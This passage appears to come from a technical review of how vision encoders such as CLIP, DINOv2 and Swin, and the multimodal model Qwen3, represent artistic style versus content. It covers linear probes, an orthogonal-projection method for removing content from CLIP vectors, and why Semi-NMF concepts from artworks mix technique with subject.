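These results are for Swin-Base, a vision model. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, but ResNet models retrieved style poorly with every transformation. Saha and colleagues did not test CLIP. They ask whether two kinds of information can be separated as a whole, which is possible even if every neuron carries both. They distinguish this question from superposition, in which many features share the same dimensions.

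University of Toronto's *Probing vision transformers across abstraction and style* tested CLIP, DINOv3 and three other encoders. It applied 1,000 painting styles to pictures of objects and recorded each image's classification token. In the late layers, the image with the most similar token had the same style less than 1% of the time. Training a linear map for style raised this to about 88%. A second linear map retrieved object identity from the same token, though this was already easy without a map.

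This study comes closest to using one procedure for both kinds of concept in the same model, but its maps needed labelled examples, and it didn't collect top-activating images. It also didn't fully separate style and object concepts. As the style maps became larger and used deeper layers, more of their wrong matches showed the same kind of object as the original image.

The difference between 1% and 88% shows that a vector can encode style even when style has little effect on overall similarity. The MonoSemanticity score may therefore be too low for many style concepts, and probably would be for the diagonal-composition unit.

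Both studies used style transfer, so their "style" is close to texture and colour. The University of Toronto study matched the average and spread of a painting's features, and the style coordinates in Saha and colleagues' study followed texture when shape and texture conflicted. Neither result shows that a linear map can isolate an art-historical style such as the Baroque.

#### CLIP and DINO on real artworks

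In *StyleDecoupler*, Jia, Zhang and Zhou (2026) used real artworks from WikiArt and from WeART, their own collection of 280,000 works. They argue that CLIP encodes both content and style, while DINOv2 suppresses style because it is trained to produce similar vectors for altered versions of the same image. They therefore use DINOv2 as a reference for content and subtract what the two models share from CLIP's vectors.

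The subtraction is an orthogonal projection. If an image's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and its content lies along (1, 0), removing the content completely leaves (0, 0.8). Jia and colleagues remove only part of it, because some content may belong with the style. They also add CLIP's vectors for GPT-4o's descriptions of style and content. The table shows how often the first search result matched the style correctly.

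| Vectors used | WikiArt | WeART |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 40.0% | 36.4% |
| CLIP | 58.4% | 66.8% |
| CLIP with DINOv2 as the content reference | 60.8% | 67.2% |
| CLIP with the descriptions | 62.1% | 68.5% |
| CLIP with both | 63.6% | 70.3% |

CLIP is clearly better than DINOv2 at this task, but it may be too strong to say that DINOv2 suppresses style. The Toronto study recovered style with a linear map from DINOv3, a later model in the same family. DINOv2 may also retain style information, but with less effect on overall similarity.

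Removing content gives a modest gain. Without the descriptions, the gain was 2.4 points on WikiArt and 0.4 on WeART. The method worked only after the researchers trained DINOv2 to match CLIP's vector space. With the original DINOv2, the results were worse than with CLIP alone.

CLIP's 58.4% on WikiArt looks surprisingly high next to the Toronto result of less than 1%. This is probably partly because real artworks in the same style often share subjects, so matching content helps find the style. In the Toronto images, every object appears in many styles, which removes this advantage.

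### Why the concepts from artworks were mixed

Many of Qwen3's art concepts combined content and style, even though a linear map can separate the two. Such maps learn from examples that specify which images share content and which share style. Semi-NMF is fitted without this information, and combining content and style can let it reconstruct the activations more efficiently.

Suppose dense black lines and tormented figures always appear together, and each contributes 1 along its own direction, giving the vector (1, 1). With separate concepts for lines and figures, the activations add up to 2. A single concept along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs the same vector with an activation of about 1.41. Semi-NMF penalizes the sum of the activations, so its objective favors the mixed concept. Using one concept instead of two also leaves room in the dictionary for another.

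The same thing can happen with objects, for example if every cow in a collection stands on grass. But it may be especially common in art, where one artist may use the same technique for a series of related scenes, as Doré did in his illustrations of Dante. The mixed concepts therefore don't show that Qwen3 is unable to represent technique and subject separately.

Running Semi-NMF on Qwen3's activations for images that show every object in every style would help explain why concepts mix objects with styles. If the concepts then separated into objects and styles, the earlier mixtures probably came from the art collection. If they stayed mixed, the model or the method would be the more likely cause.
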